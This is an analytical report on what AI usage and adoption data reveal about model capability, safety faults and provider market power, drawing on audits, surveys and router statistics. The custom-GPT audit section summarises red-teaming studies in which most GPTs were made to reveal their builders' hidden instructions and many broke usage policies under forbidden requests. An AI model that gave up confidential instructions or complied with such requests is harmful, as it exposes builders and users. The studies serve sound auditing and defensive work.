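| Other models' tokens | 90 trillion | 80 trillion | 80 trillion | 90 trillion |
| Heron's share | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Price per million tokens | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Heron's revenue | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million | $22.5 million |

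If Heron improved, customers tested it, liked the results and moved work to it from competing models. If its maker halved the price, existing customers sent it more of their routine work and a few new customers arrived, but revenue stayed flat. If agent runs got longer, the same customers made the same number of requests, but each request used more than twice as many tokens.

The change in behaviour needed for the longer runs is surprisingly small. *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* (2026), citing OpenRouter data, puts agent work at about 15 times the tokens of ordinary use per request. If 9% of Heron's requests changed from ordinary questions to agent work, the average request would grow about 2.3 times:

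0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 15 = 2.26

The router's ranking shows only tokens and share, which could rise because a model got better, runs got longer, or its price fell. Counts of customers and requests would identify longer runs, because neither would rise. Price history and revenue would identify a price cut. Revenue alone can't distinguish a better model from longer runs because it rises with both, although discounts for cached input would make the rise smaller for longer runs.

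Real changes in use are hard to attribute to capability because causes overlap. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with better results and a lower price on the same day, so either could explain a rise in use. To separate them, an analyst could look at customers whose price didn't change, such as those on fixed contracts, or compare the new model with its predecessor on identical tasks. Longer runs can also be a sign of capability, since developers give longer jobs to models that can finish them, but a weaker model can produce the same token count by repeating failed steps. Telling these apart requires knowing how many jobs the agents finished and how many results users accepted, which a router's token records don't include.

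A better model can lose token share. If a new version of Heron finished the same jobs with half the tokens and gained no new customers, its share would fall from 10% to about 5%.

### Models and abilities outside the figures

A model that its provider has not released has no customers and does not appear in usage rankings, however capable it is. Because providers decide when to release a model, a sudden jump in use can come months after the jump in capability.

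Some unreleased models reach developers under false names. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 first appeared on OpenRouter as "Optimus Alpha". In November 2026 a model called "Crouton Alpha" processed 5.1 trillion tokens there in a week. The site listed its maker only as "stealth", so readers could see the heavy use but couldn't attribute it to a company.

Usage data are just as hard to interpret when a provider restricts a model's release. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking, gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The number of organisations using it therefore reflected Anthropic's choices rather than developers' preferences. A ranking of models by public use that month would have omitted a model that Anthropic considered too capable to sell openly.

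Most developers never use a model's rarest abilities, even when the model is generally available. A retailer's assistant could answer questions about sofas for years without revealing whether the underlying model can find an unknown flaw in an operating system or help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Few people request such help, providers try to block many of the requests, and an ability may appear only when an expert gives the model the right tools and many attempts.

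A sample of real traffic would probably miss rare uses of a capability. If a model on OpenRouter wrote a working attack on a previously unknown flaw in response to 100 requests in a month, the site's 0.25% sample of prompts would have a 22% chance of including even one of them, and any it did include would probably be labeled "programming". To find out whether a model can write such an attack, someone has to test it for that purpose, with enough skill and time that a failure would be evidence that it can't.

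## What use can say about safety

If a furniture retailer's support assistant and ChatGPT ran on the same model, they could share a fault, but it would reach far more people through ChatGPT. Suppose the model gives a dangerously wrong answer once in a million replies. The retailer's assistant, with 10,000 questions a month, would give one such answer about every eight years. ChatGPT, with the billion messages a day that Sam Altman reported in December 2024, would give about 1,000 a day.

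Safeguards change the total, so a full estimate needs three numbers:

harmful answers = replies × share of replies with the fault × share of those that get past the safeguards

Adoption data help estimate how many replies a model gives, and so how many people a fault could reach. They don't show how often the fault appears or how well the safeguards work. A count of incidents doesn't show these either, because different combinations of the two can produce the same count. If ChatGPT produced 1,000 bad answers a day and a filter stopped 90% of them, users would see 100. They would also see 100 if it produced 10,000 and the filter stopped 99%. Telling these cases apart requires testing the products.

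### Audits of custom GPTs

Several groups have audited OpenAI's GPT Store, and their headline rates range from under 1% to about 90%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues followed three GPT stores for ten months for *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024). In February 2024 they tested whether the 10,000 GPTs with the most conversations kept their set-up confidential. Of the 7,706 that were still public, 6,920 (90%) revealed the instructions their builders had written. Of the 2,638 with uploaded files, 88% disclosed the file names and 13% the contents. Technical problems lowered the figure for contents, so it doesn't show that the files were well protected.

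When a GPT reveals its instructions, this mainly hurts its builder, because others can copy the work. The fault was common across the platform, but builders could do something about it. From March, the share of the 500 most popular GPTs that revealed their instructions fell by more than ten percentage points. Of the 196 GPTs that stayed in that group for all 21 weekly checks, 36 stopped revealing their instructions and 110 revealed them every time. A fix by OpenAI would presumably have changed nearly all of them, so the improvement probably came from individual builders.

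Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested whether GPTs broke OpenAI's usage policies. They searched the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", collected 821 GPTs and completed tests on 782. Each GPT received five plain requests for something the policies forbid, and another model judged the replies. A GPT failed if any reply broke a policy. Overall, 58.7% failed, including 98% of the romantic GPTs, about two-thirds of the academic ones and 7.4% of the cybersecurity ones.

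The judging model agreed with a human on 39 of 40 test replies. Each GPT had five chances to fail, so if every error were a false alarm, an error rate of one in 40 would fail about 12% of GPTs that did nothing wrong. The true false-alarm rate must have been lower for cybersecurity GPTs, since only 7.4% of them failed in total. Errors could still account for much of that 7.4%, but they can't explain the result for romantic GPTs.

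Rodriguez and colleagues then sent the same requests to OpenAI's base models and could compare the results directly for 688 GPTs. The custom GPTs failed on 55.5% of these sets of requests and GPT-4 on 52.6%, and the verdicts matched 93% of the time. Most of the faults therefore came from the base model. For example, a document-search GPT wrote a whole university essay when asked, as ChatGPT would. Some romantic GPTs went further than the base model, with fixed personas or links to outside companion services, and in those cases the builder was responsible.

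Popularity barely predicted which GPTs would fail. The rank correlation between a GPT's number of chats and its compliance was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

*GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for GPTs with an openly forbidden purpose, such as fraud or malware. Between March and October 2024, the researchers searched the official store for 10,000 common English words and collected 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored each one's name, description and suggested questions, and two people checked the 3,166 that scored highest. The reviewers agreed that 2,051 of the GPTs, or 0.27% of the total, were misused. The paper also reports that Su and colleagues found eight misused GPTs in a manual review of 1,000.

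| Audit | GPTs checked | How the researchers chose them | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7,706 | Most conversations | Revealed the builder's instructions | 90% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 | Keywords on three sensitive subjects | Broke a policy in at least one of five replies | 58.7% |
| Su and colleagues | 1,000 | A broad range of functions | Judged misused in a manual review | 0.8% |
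| Shen and colleagues | 755,297 | Searches for common words | Openly forbidden purpose | 0.27% |

Applying the 58.7% rate to all 755,297 GPTs that Shen and colleagues collected would give about 443,000 that break policy, compared with the 2,051 they found. The 58.7% rate doesn't represent the whole store, because it comes from a sample chosen with keywords meant to find violations. But Shen and colleagues would miss a GPT that wrote students' essays if its description looked innocent. Neither rate measures harm, since writing an essay on request breaks a rule for GPTs but is also a common use of ChatGPT.

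The misused GPTs averaged 361 conversations each, or about 740,000 in all, which is a tiny share of the store's traffic. A single GPT that rewrote text to get past AI detectors accounted for roughly 300,000 of them. These figures help to show how far the misused GPTs reached, but not what happened in the conversations. When the researchers clicked the GPTs' own suggested questions, some GPTs refused to answer. Among those that used no tools, the share of questions answered ranged from 46% for hate speech to 94% for advice on government decisions such as asylum.

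Conversation counts also don't measure how much harm dangerous links cause. Shen and colleagues found 446 GPTs whose builders' listed websites led to domains that security firms had flagged, mostly for phishing or malware. The GPTs that led to one suspected malware site had 139,435 conversations in total, but nobody knows how many of those users clicked the link. Because the risk came from the builder's website, even a perfectly safe model would not have prevented it.

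OpenAI responded differently to the two policy audits. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 GPTs on 11 September 2024, and two weeks later 1,316 of them were gone, though five builders had replaced GPTs that OpenAI removed. When Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their results, OpenAI replied five days later and pointed them to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time. Two weeks after that, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone. GPTs that advertise a forbidden purpose are easier to remove, and removing a GPT doesn't prevent replies that ChatGPT would also give.

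The removals show that OpenAI's review let at least 1,316 unacceptable GPTs through, but rating the review also requires knowing how many it blocked. The review would have stopped about 99% of unacceptable GPTs if it had blocked 200,000 before publication, and about 13% if it had blocked 200.

Cost can't have been the main obstacle to more testing. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on writing the requests and judging the replies, about 1.3 cents per GPT. At that price, testing all 755,297 GPTs in the larger collection would have cost about $9,700, plus the cost of running the GPTs.

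### Data that GPTs send elsewhere

The actions that connect GPTs to outside services also have faults. In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) collected 119,274 GPTs and the 4,592 actions inside them in May 2024. They used a language model to classify the data each action needed, based on its description, then compared those data types with the action's privacy policy.

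The actions requested 145 types of data, and a fifth requested ten or more. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed everything they collected, although nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. Wu and colleagues also report that 9.1% of GPTs contained actions that collected passwords, access tokens or similar credentials, which OpenAI prohibits. The 9.1% must refer to GPTs that use actions, because Shen and colleagues found outside APIs in fewer than 3% of GPTs.

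These faults come from the developers of the actions and from OpenAI's enforcement of its own rules, not from the base model. The study measured what data the actions were set up to request. An action that can receive a home address may need it to deliver furniture, and one that asks for a password may have had no users.

The share of GPTs found to have such connections depends heavily on the sample. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found that 109 of 500 sampled GPTs, or 22%, relied on outside services, about eight times the share in the larger collection by Shen and colleagues. In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026) examined 5,286 GPTs whose API calls could carry 44,102 data fields, about eight per GPT. Measuring exposure would also require the number of people who filled in each field, which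 only OpenAI and the services that received the data could count.

### Insecure MCP servers

An MCP server that accepts requests from anyone can expose whatever it connects to, even if the model works perfectly.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the public internet, 40.55% of which offered their tools with no authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled at random were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database that let anyone who connected look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The 40.55% figure counts both kinds of server equally, so it does not measure how much harm the missing authentication could cause.

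Zhou and colleagues also tested servers that use OAuth, a standard way for people to sign in and give a program limited access to their accounts. All 119 servers they could fully test had at least one flaw. The 119 came from 2,428 servers with OAuth, and the researchers had to leave out 316 because of strict company access controls. Those 316 probably included the best-protected servers, so the result doesn't mean that every server with OAuth is flawed.

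Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, sent test requests to 414 live servers in July 2026 and reported 68 vulnerabilities to their maintainers, about one for every six servers. The headline figure was that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth, but some of those used passwords or API keys instead. In the largest of Padilla's scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) required no credential. Padilla worked alone, and the tests left out servers that rejected every request, which excluded some of the better-protected ones.

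In a much larger study, *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry without contacting any of them. The scanner flagged serious weaknesses in 11.1%. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's warnings by hand and found that only 56% were correct. Among warnings that a server might run commands supplied by an outsider, only 17% were correct. Adjusting for false alarms lowered the share of servers with serious weaknesses to about 7.6%, or roughly 1,100 servers.

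Kraishan's data include each project's number of GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. When other factors were equal, a server with 2.7 times as many stars had 22% lower odds of a serious warning. This effect is weak, and simple rank correlations between stars and warnings were close to zero, so choosing the most popular server gives a buyer little assurance that it is secure.

An audit can also go out of date without the user noticing. Among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% changed their descriptions or destinations while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 moved their remote address to a different host. Many of these changes were probably routine, but a company that approved a server could later be sending its requests to a different machine.

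The number of known vulnerabilities is a poor measure of how insecure MCP software is. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 entries from the public catalogue of software flaws and confirmed that 24 concerned MCP. These 24 affected servers, the applications that connect to them and the software kits that developers build on, but none was a fault in a base model. The catalogue lists only flaws that someone has found and reported, so a carefully studied server can have more entries than a less secure one that nobody has examined.

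No single provider could fix all this. The first MCP specification, in November 2024, didn't require authentication for remote servers. A revision in March 2025 adopted OAuth, but each maintainer still had to update their existing servers. According to Padilla, some fixed their servers within a day, others hadn't replied after weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running online. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of the projects listed on six MCP marketplaces as low-value or abandoned. A flaw in one of those projects may affect nobody, or it may affect a company that installed the project and forgot about it.

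### An audit that finds no faults

If an auditor tests 300 randomly chosen apps from a store of 4,000 and finds no faults, the store could still contain about 40 faulty apps.

Suppose an auditor checks 300 apps picked at random from a store of 4,000 and finds no faults. If a share *p* of the apps is faulty, the chance of this result is about (1 − *p*)^300. At *p* = 1%, that is 4.9%, so a store with 1% faulty apps would pass the audit about one time in 20, and a store with a higher share would pass less often. By the usual 95% standard, the audit rules out rates above about 1%, or 40 apps in 4,000. A more exact calculation, which accounts for the 300 apps already cleared, gives about 38 apps. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* clean results.

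This assumes that the test always detects a fault. If it catches only half of the faulty apps, the limit doubles to about 2%, or 80 apps. Reducing the limit to four apps with a perfect test would require auditing about 2,100 of the 4,000.

The limit applies to apps, not to users. The 40 faulty apps could have no users, or one of them could be the most popular app in the store. An auditor can use adoption data to decide which apps to test first. Zhang and colleagues found that the top 1% of GPTs received 90% of daily use. If apps followed the same pattern, an auditor could cover most of the use by testing the 40 most popular ones, then sample the rest at random. The popular apps would need repeat tests, since developers can change them after they pass.

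### Misuse reports and bans

OpenAI publishes reports on accounts it has banned for misuse. One of them, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), describes two influence campaigns. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), Russian operatives used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America and create fake leaked documents. Local recruits, apparently unaware of who was behind the centre, seem to have written much of its published research themselves. The Iranian operators placed articles under invented journalists' names.

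These reports are good evidence that particular people misused ChatGPT in particular ways, and they give other companies something to look for. But they are case studies, so they can't show how common misuse is. An earlier report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that OpenAI banned, but these are only the groups that OpenAI found and chose to write about.

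Even an exact count of bans would need a denominator, the number of accounts among which the provider found them. It would also need an estimate of how many misusers the provider missed. Suppose a small provider with 10 million accounts and a large one with 100 million each ban 1,000 accounts in a year, and that every ban is justified. The small provider has ten times as many bans per account. Which has more misuse depends on how hard each one looks:

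| | Small provider | Large provider, if it catches 5% | Large provider, if it catches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Bans | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bans per million accounts | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of misusers caught | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| Accounts misusing the model | 2,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Misusers per million accounts | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |

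Suppose a small provider catches and bans half of its misusers, and a large provider's ban rate is a tenth as high. If the large provider catches 5% of its misusers, the two have the same rate of misuse. If it catches 1%, its rate of misuse is five times the small provider's. A provider that doubles its investigations team could double its bans while misuse stays the same, and news outlets might report that as a surge in abuse.

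Providers could estimate how much misuse they miss by reviewing a random sample of accounts. If staff at the small provider reviewed 100,000 accounts and found 20 misusers, that would suggest a rate of about 200 per million, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 310. If the provider's automatic system had already flagged ten of the 20, it would be catching about half of all misusers.

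Anthropic has published one figure for rule-breaking as a share of a total, reporting that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules. A few customers who send very large numbers of requests could account for most of that revenue, and the figure covers only the rule-breaking that Anthropic identified.

Accounts are also an awkward unit for measuring misuse because a banned person can open another account or use another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. Three providers that each see a third of a campaign may each judge their part too small to act on. If all three do act, adding up their reports would count the campaign three times.

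### Privacy and monitoring

Reviewing accounts at random means reading people's conversations, which many customers pay to prevent. Some businesses arrange for OpenAI to keep none of their API traffic, an option called zero data retention. A provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it can't look back later for patterns. That matters most for misuse spread over many ordinary-looking requests. One request to write a journalist's biography or translate an article about Bolivia would rarely raise suspicion, but hundreds from related accounts might.

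Private traffic also distorts the number of bans. Suppose the small provider in the table catches half of the 2,000 misusers in traffic it can review. Then customers who account for 600 of those misusers switch to zero retention. If the provider catches none of the 600 and still catches half of the rest, its bans fall from 1,000 to 700. Its next report would show 30% fewer bans even though the amount of misuse had not changed.

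The loss may be smaller in practice, because companies that arrange zero retention are often hospitals, banks and similar firms that the provider can identify and that have reasons to police their own staff. The risk is greater when such a customer runs a public app, because the provider may know the company but nothing about its users. The company can monitor those users itself, since their conversations pass through its software. The builder of a custom GPT can't monitor users this way, and may learn that the GPT gives harmful advice only if someone complains.

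Keeping data creates its own safety risks, because stored prompts can include medical records, passwords and unreleased code that a breach or a curious employee could expose. A time limit on storage reduces that risk while still allowing some review. Responsibility for review can also move from one company to another. In June 2026 Anthropic could review traffic to its Fable 5 model on Amazon Bedrock, but by November only AWS could. A count of Anthropic's bans may therefore leave out misuse that AWS finds there.

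When people run open-weight models on private machines, the models' makers have no logs to review and no accounts to ban. If misusers moved from ChatGPT to such models, OpenAI would ban fewer accounts, but total misuse might not fall.

### Many products on one model

Providers' usage figures can help show how many products would fail together. Suppose 1,000 products each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, about ten products fail each month. If the failures all come from one shared model, no products fail in most months, but about once every eight years all 1,000 fail at the same time. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but a single product's record would not show its users that the others could fail too.

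The audit by Rodriguez and colleagues shows how many failures can come from the shared model. Of the 382 GPTs that failed in their comparison with GPT-4, 348 failed on requests that GPT-4 also failed. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that the base model's behaviour could spread in the same way to other products built on OpenAI's models, such as office software. An auditor who tested each product separately might report hundreds of faults that one change to the model would fix.

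A provider's market share gives only a rough idea of this dependence, because a single customer's product may have many users. Paying two providers doesn't guarantee a backup. Most of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also pay OpenAI, but a firm may use Claude for code and ChatGPT for writing. To switch quickly during an outage, it would need to have tested its product on both.

Products built on different models can also share faults. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* found that many MCP projects depend on the same few software components, so a flaw in one component could affect servers run by unrelated owners.

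Faults in a model that the provider hosts can be quicker to repair. OpenAI can update the model once, while Padilla had to report 68 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of the affected servers and wait for each to act. But developers who stay on an older version will keep the fault unless the provider repairs that version too.

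## What use can say about market power

A provider whose model runs inside thousands of products has leverage over the firms that make them if those firms can't easily leave. Market power is the ability to worsen terms, by raising prices, cutting quality or withdrawing access, without losing so many customers that the change becomes unprofitable.

How many customers a provider can afford to lose depends on its margin. Suppose it charges $100 for a batch of tokens that costs $50 to process, then raises the price to $110. Its profit on each batch grows from $50 to $60, so the increase pays if the provider keeps more than five-sixths of its sales. Economists call the other sixth the critical loss:

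critical loss = price rise ÷ (price rise + margin) = 10 ÷ (10 + 50) = 16.7%

A provider's market share doesn't show how much business it would lose by raising prices. Suppose a furniture retailer has built an assistant on the provider's API. If the assistant uses only features that rivals have copied, the retailer's engineers could move it to a rival by changing two settings and rerunning their tests. If it depends on stored conversations and hosted agents, the retailer might accept the higher price. The retailer's usage adds the same amount to the provider's share in both cases.

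### A concentration index from two indicators

Competition authorities summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, they square each company's percentage share and add the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. Menlo's survey and OpenRouter's request counts give very different results for the autumn of 2026:

| | Menlo Ventures | OpenRouter |
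|---|---|---|
| What the shares measure | API spending, September | Requests through one router, week of 19 October |
| Largest shares | 55%, 31%, 9% | 26.5%, 20.1%, 18.5%, 10.7% |
| Their squares, added up | 4,067 | 1,563 |
| Next five model makers | Not listed | 64 |
| Index | 4,067 | 1,627 |
| Most that unlisted companies could add | 25 | 14 |

Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, according to JD Supra's *What You Need to Know*. The 2010 guidelines set those levels at 200 and 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The market's index is more than twice the current 1,800 threshold when calculated from Menlo's figures, and just below it when calculated from OpenRouter's.

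An index above 1,800 is not illegal, because the threshold applies only to mergers. A merger of companies with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the index would rise by 3,410 points on Menlo's figures. On OpenRouter's, it would rise by 204 to about 1,830, also enough to trigger the presumption. The two sets of figures differ much more on whether small deals would trigger it. If Anthropic bought a rival with a 1% share, the index would rise by 110 points on Menlo's figures and 11 on OpenRouter's.

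Whether OpenRouter's or Menlo's figures are the better guide depends on what customers would buy if their current model got worse. OpenRouter's customers use models from many companies and send many of their requests to cheap open-weight models. OpenRouter's lower score is relevant to a bank that would accept those models in place of Claude. If the bank's security team would reject them, its choice is closer to Menlo's list of three.

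Markets can look far more concentrated when they are defined narrowly. Demirer and colleagues calculated a concentration index for each kind of use on OpenRouter in 2025. Translation scored nearly 8,000, about the same as a market split 89% to 11% between two model makers. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and the index for all uses together was much lower. They caution that these categories aren't necessarily markets in the legal sense. Translation was the most concentrated category but also among the cheapest, at an average of $0.17 per million input tokens.

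The trend also depends on the data. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, used a dataset that draws on OpenRouter and found that the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. Menlo's shares for November 2025 give an index of at least 2,770, so by Menlo's figures concentration rose by well over 1,000 points in ten months.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of squared market shares, works only with shares of a whole. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* (2026) reports a survey of about 500 firms, in which 56% used OpenAI's models and planned to continue, 48% said the same of Claude and 40% of Gemini. The article calls these percentages shares, but they add up to 144% because many firms already have more than one supplier. Squaring the percentages and adding the results gives 7,040, which would wrongly suggest a near-monopoly.

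### Prices and entry

The study by Demirer and colleagues is also the main academic evidence on competition between models. It uses OpenRouter prices starting in July 2023, OpenRouter usage data starting in January 2025, and daily records from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and Fradkin also works at Amazon. Both companies sell access to models.

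One study found that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price developers paid hardly changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. It stayed near $1 per million input tokens and ranged from about $2 to $4 per million output tokens. These averages exclude discounts for cached input.

Open-weight models accounted for most of the visible price competition. Each week, a company hosting an open-weight model had a 5.5% chance of changing its price, compared with 1.8% for a closed model. Weighted by tokens, the chances were 10.5% and 0.9%. Closed models mostly stayed at their launch price for as long as they were sold, and cloud providers that resold them charged almost exactly the maker's price. Makers of closed models competed mainly by releasing a better model at the old price.

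Open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed ones after adjusting for benchmark scores. This gap could reflect market power or qualities that benchmarks don't measure.

The price response that the study measured among hosts of open-weight models, about 1.1% of use for each 1% of price, doesn't settle the matter. In standard theory, a seller maximising its profit sets a margin of 1 divided by that response:

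margin = 1 ÷ 1.11 = 90%

A 90% margin is hard to believe for companies that sell identical models and can undercut one another. More likely, many developers don't react to a price change within days, so the estimate understates how many would eventually leave. The four economists also call the estimate preliminary.

Entry was quick, but mostly in open-weight models. Between January and December 2025, the number of model makers that had ever appeared on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85, and the number of models from about 250 to 650. The number of companies hosting models rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90. All these counts include some that have since left. Of the 85 makers, 75 released open-weight models. Only ten made closed ones, and that number hadn't changed since April. At least ten companies hosted each of the 14 most widely available open-weight models, while most closed models had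 a single seller.

The leading provider also changed. Anthropic peaked at about half of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025, Google reached just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both after August. Tunguz reports that turnover among open-weight models continued into 2026, when DeepSeek lost its lead to MiniMax and Kimi and later partly recovered. In OpenRouter's ranking for the thirty days ending in late October 2026, seven of the ten most-used models either had more than tripled their tokens from the previous thirty days or had not existed then.

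### Using two suppliers and being able to leave one

Multi-homing, or using several providers at once, weakens a provider's hold on customers because they already have an alternative. On Azure, more than 75% of firms used a single model each month in mid-2023, and just over 50% did two years later. But among firms that used at least two models in June 2025, most still concentrated more than 90% of their use on one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms used the other models mainly to experiment.

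The measure counts models, not suppliers. OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm using two models could still depend entirely on OpenAI. A firm that used one model on Azure and bought Claude from Amazon would appear to use only one. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of firms using the two models that had been most popular on Azure fell at once. Firms can evidently change models quickly, but this example doesn't show how quickly they would leave OpenAI.

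Surveys of buyers can show whether companies use more than one supplier. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 78% of large companies used OpenAI's models in live products and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* described the market as consolidating into an oligopoly, a market with a few dominant sellers. This is compatible with companies using both suppliers, since a company may split its work between two and have no third worth considering.

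A firm can also have an account with a provider without building much on its platform. Marshall reports that 52 of the 75 firms that used OpenAI's agent platform in August 2026 called it their main one (69%), compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's (38%). The Anthropic customers surveyed were more likely than the OpenAI customers to have their main system elsewhere, so they could probably drop Anthropic with less work. Both groups are small, and some firms belong to both.

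### Computing power and distribution

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about 23 times its revenue over the twelve months to September 2026. The payments run over many years, but few newcomers could sign such contracts. This helps explain why the number of closed-model makers stopped growing.

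Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power, resell models and invest in the companies that make them. Google's own Gemini competes with the Claude models it resells. Each cloud company could, in principle, favour one maker when capacity is short or give its own product the best place in its catalogue. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud companies, so they may have some market power that the index calculated from makers' shares wouldn't measure.

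Model makers also control a way to reach users through their own assistants. OpenAI decides which plugins ChatGPT lists in its directory and which it recommends. A software company may be able to choose among five models and still need OpenAI's approval to reach ChatGPT's users.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, which makes a code editor with AI built in, less than a week's notice that it was ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also cited a shortage of computing power.

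Windsurf then cut the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter, looked for Claude capacity from other hosts, and removed free users' direct access to the Claude 3 models, according to *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025), which Windsurf issued before Cognition bought it. Users could keep using Claude by entering their own Anthropic API key. On 16 July, about six weeks later, Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. By then the OpenAI deal had collapsed and Cognition had agreed to buy Windsurf.

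Windsurf had a substitute ready within days, which is evidence against Anthropic having market power. But Windsurf had been willing to pay for Claude throughout, wanted to keep recommending it, and brought it back as soon as it could. Gemini kept the product running without fully replacing Claude. Computing power was also scarce, and a provider that can sell all its capacity to other customers loses little by refusing one, even in a market with many competitors.

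### Subscriptions in other companies' coding tools

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside coding tools such as OpenCode and Cline from using Claude subscriptions. The tools could still use the API, where users pay for every token. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* (2026), a blog post by a developer who uses Claude Code every day, says the block came without notice and the written terms followed about six weeks later. In April Anthropic told subscribers that their plans no longer covered outside tools and gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026).

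The blog post estimates that someone on the $200 monthly plan could use $1,000 to $5,800 worth of tokens by running agents constantly. For such a person, switching to API prices meant paying five to 29 times as much. Anthropic's separate credits, announced in May and worth $20 to $200 a month, softened the change for light users but did little for heavy ones.

Builders moved quickly. Around February, OpenAI agreed to let OpenCode, OpenHands and RooCode accept its subscriptions. OpenCode removed its Anthropic code in March after a legal demand; 540 people gave the change a thumbs-down and 18 approved. The blogger says every team they talk to now uses at least two providers, though the blogger still prefers Claude Code.

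The dispute had no visible effect on Anthropic's totals. In April the company passed OpenAI in Ramp's count of business customers, and its revenue rose 144% that quarter. This growth doesn't prove that Anthropic could worsen terms at will, because the customers it drove away were probably costing it money. A price rise for profitable customers would be a better test.

The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes something closer to that test. Anthropic took a hard line on discounts for large customers that had used up the tokens they bought, while OpenAI offered more flexible terms. Anthropic's stance suggests it expected most of those customers to stay, though OpenAI's offer gave them a reason to leave.

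Google made a move similar to Anthropic's. In *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complain that Google banned paying accounts for connecting outside tools, and one asks it to slow down heavy users instead. OpenAI, by contrast, extended its subscriptions to more partners in September. If it had done the same as Google and Anthropic, a developer who wanted a flat-rate plan in an independent tool would have had few options.

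### Providers that compete with their customers

A company that makes a coding tool may buy its model from a provider that sells a rival tool. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies' spending on coding agents from the model makers grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on other coding tools grew 2.9 times to $10 billion. The model makers' share of that spending therefore rose from less than a quarter to 71%.

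The gap between subscription and API prices puts these tools at a disadvantage. If a heavy user of Claude Code gets $1,000 of tokens from a $200 plan, an independent tool that buys the same tokens at API prices would lose $800 by matching the offer. Competition lawyers use the term "margin squeeze" for cases where a supplier's own retail price is too low for rivals that buy from it to make a profit. Whether that happens here depends on average use, because a provider can cover its heavy users' costs with light users' fees, and an independent tool can try the same.

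Some builders have responded by making models themselves. Cursor, which makes a code editor, and Cognition released their own coding models in October 2025 but still sell access to other companies' models. A builder with its own model can move routine work to it and pay the expensive supplier only for hard tasks.

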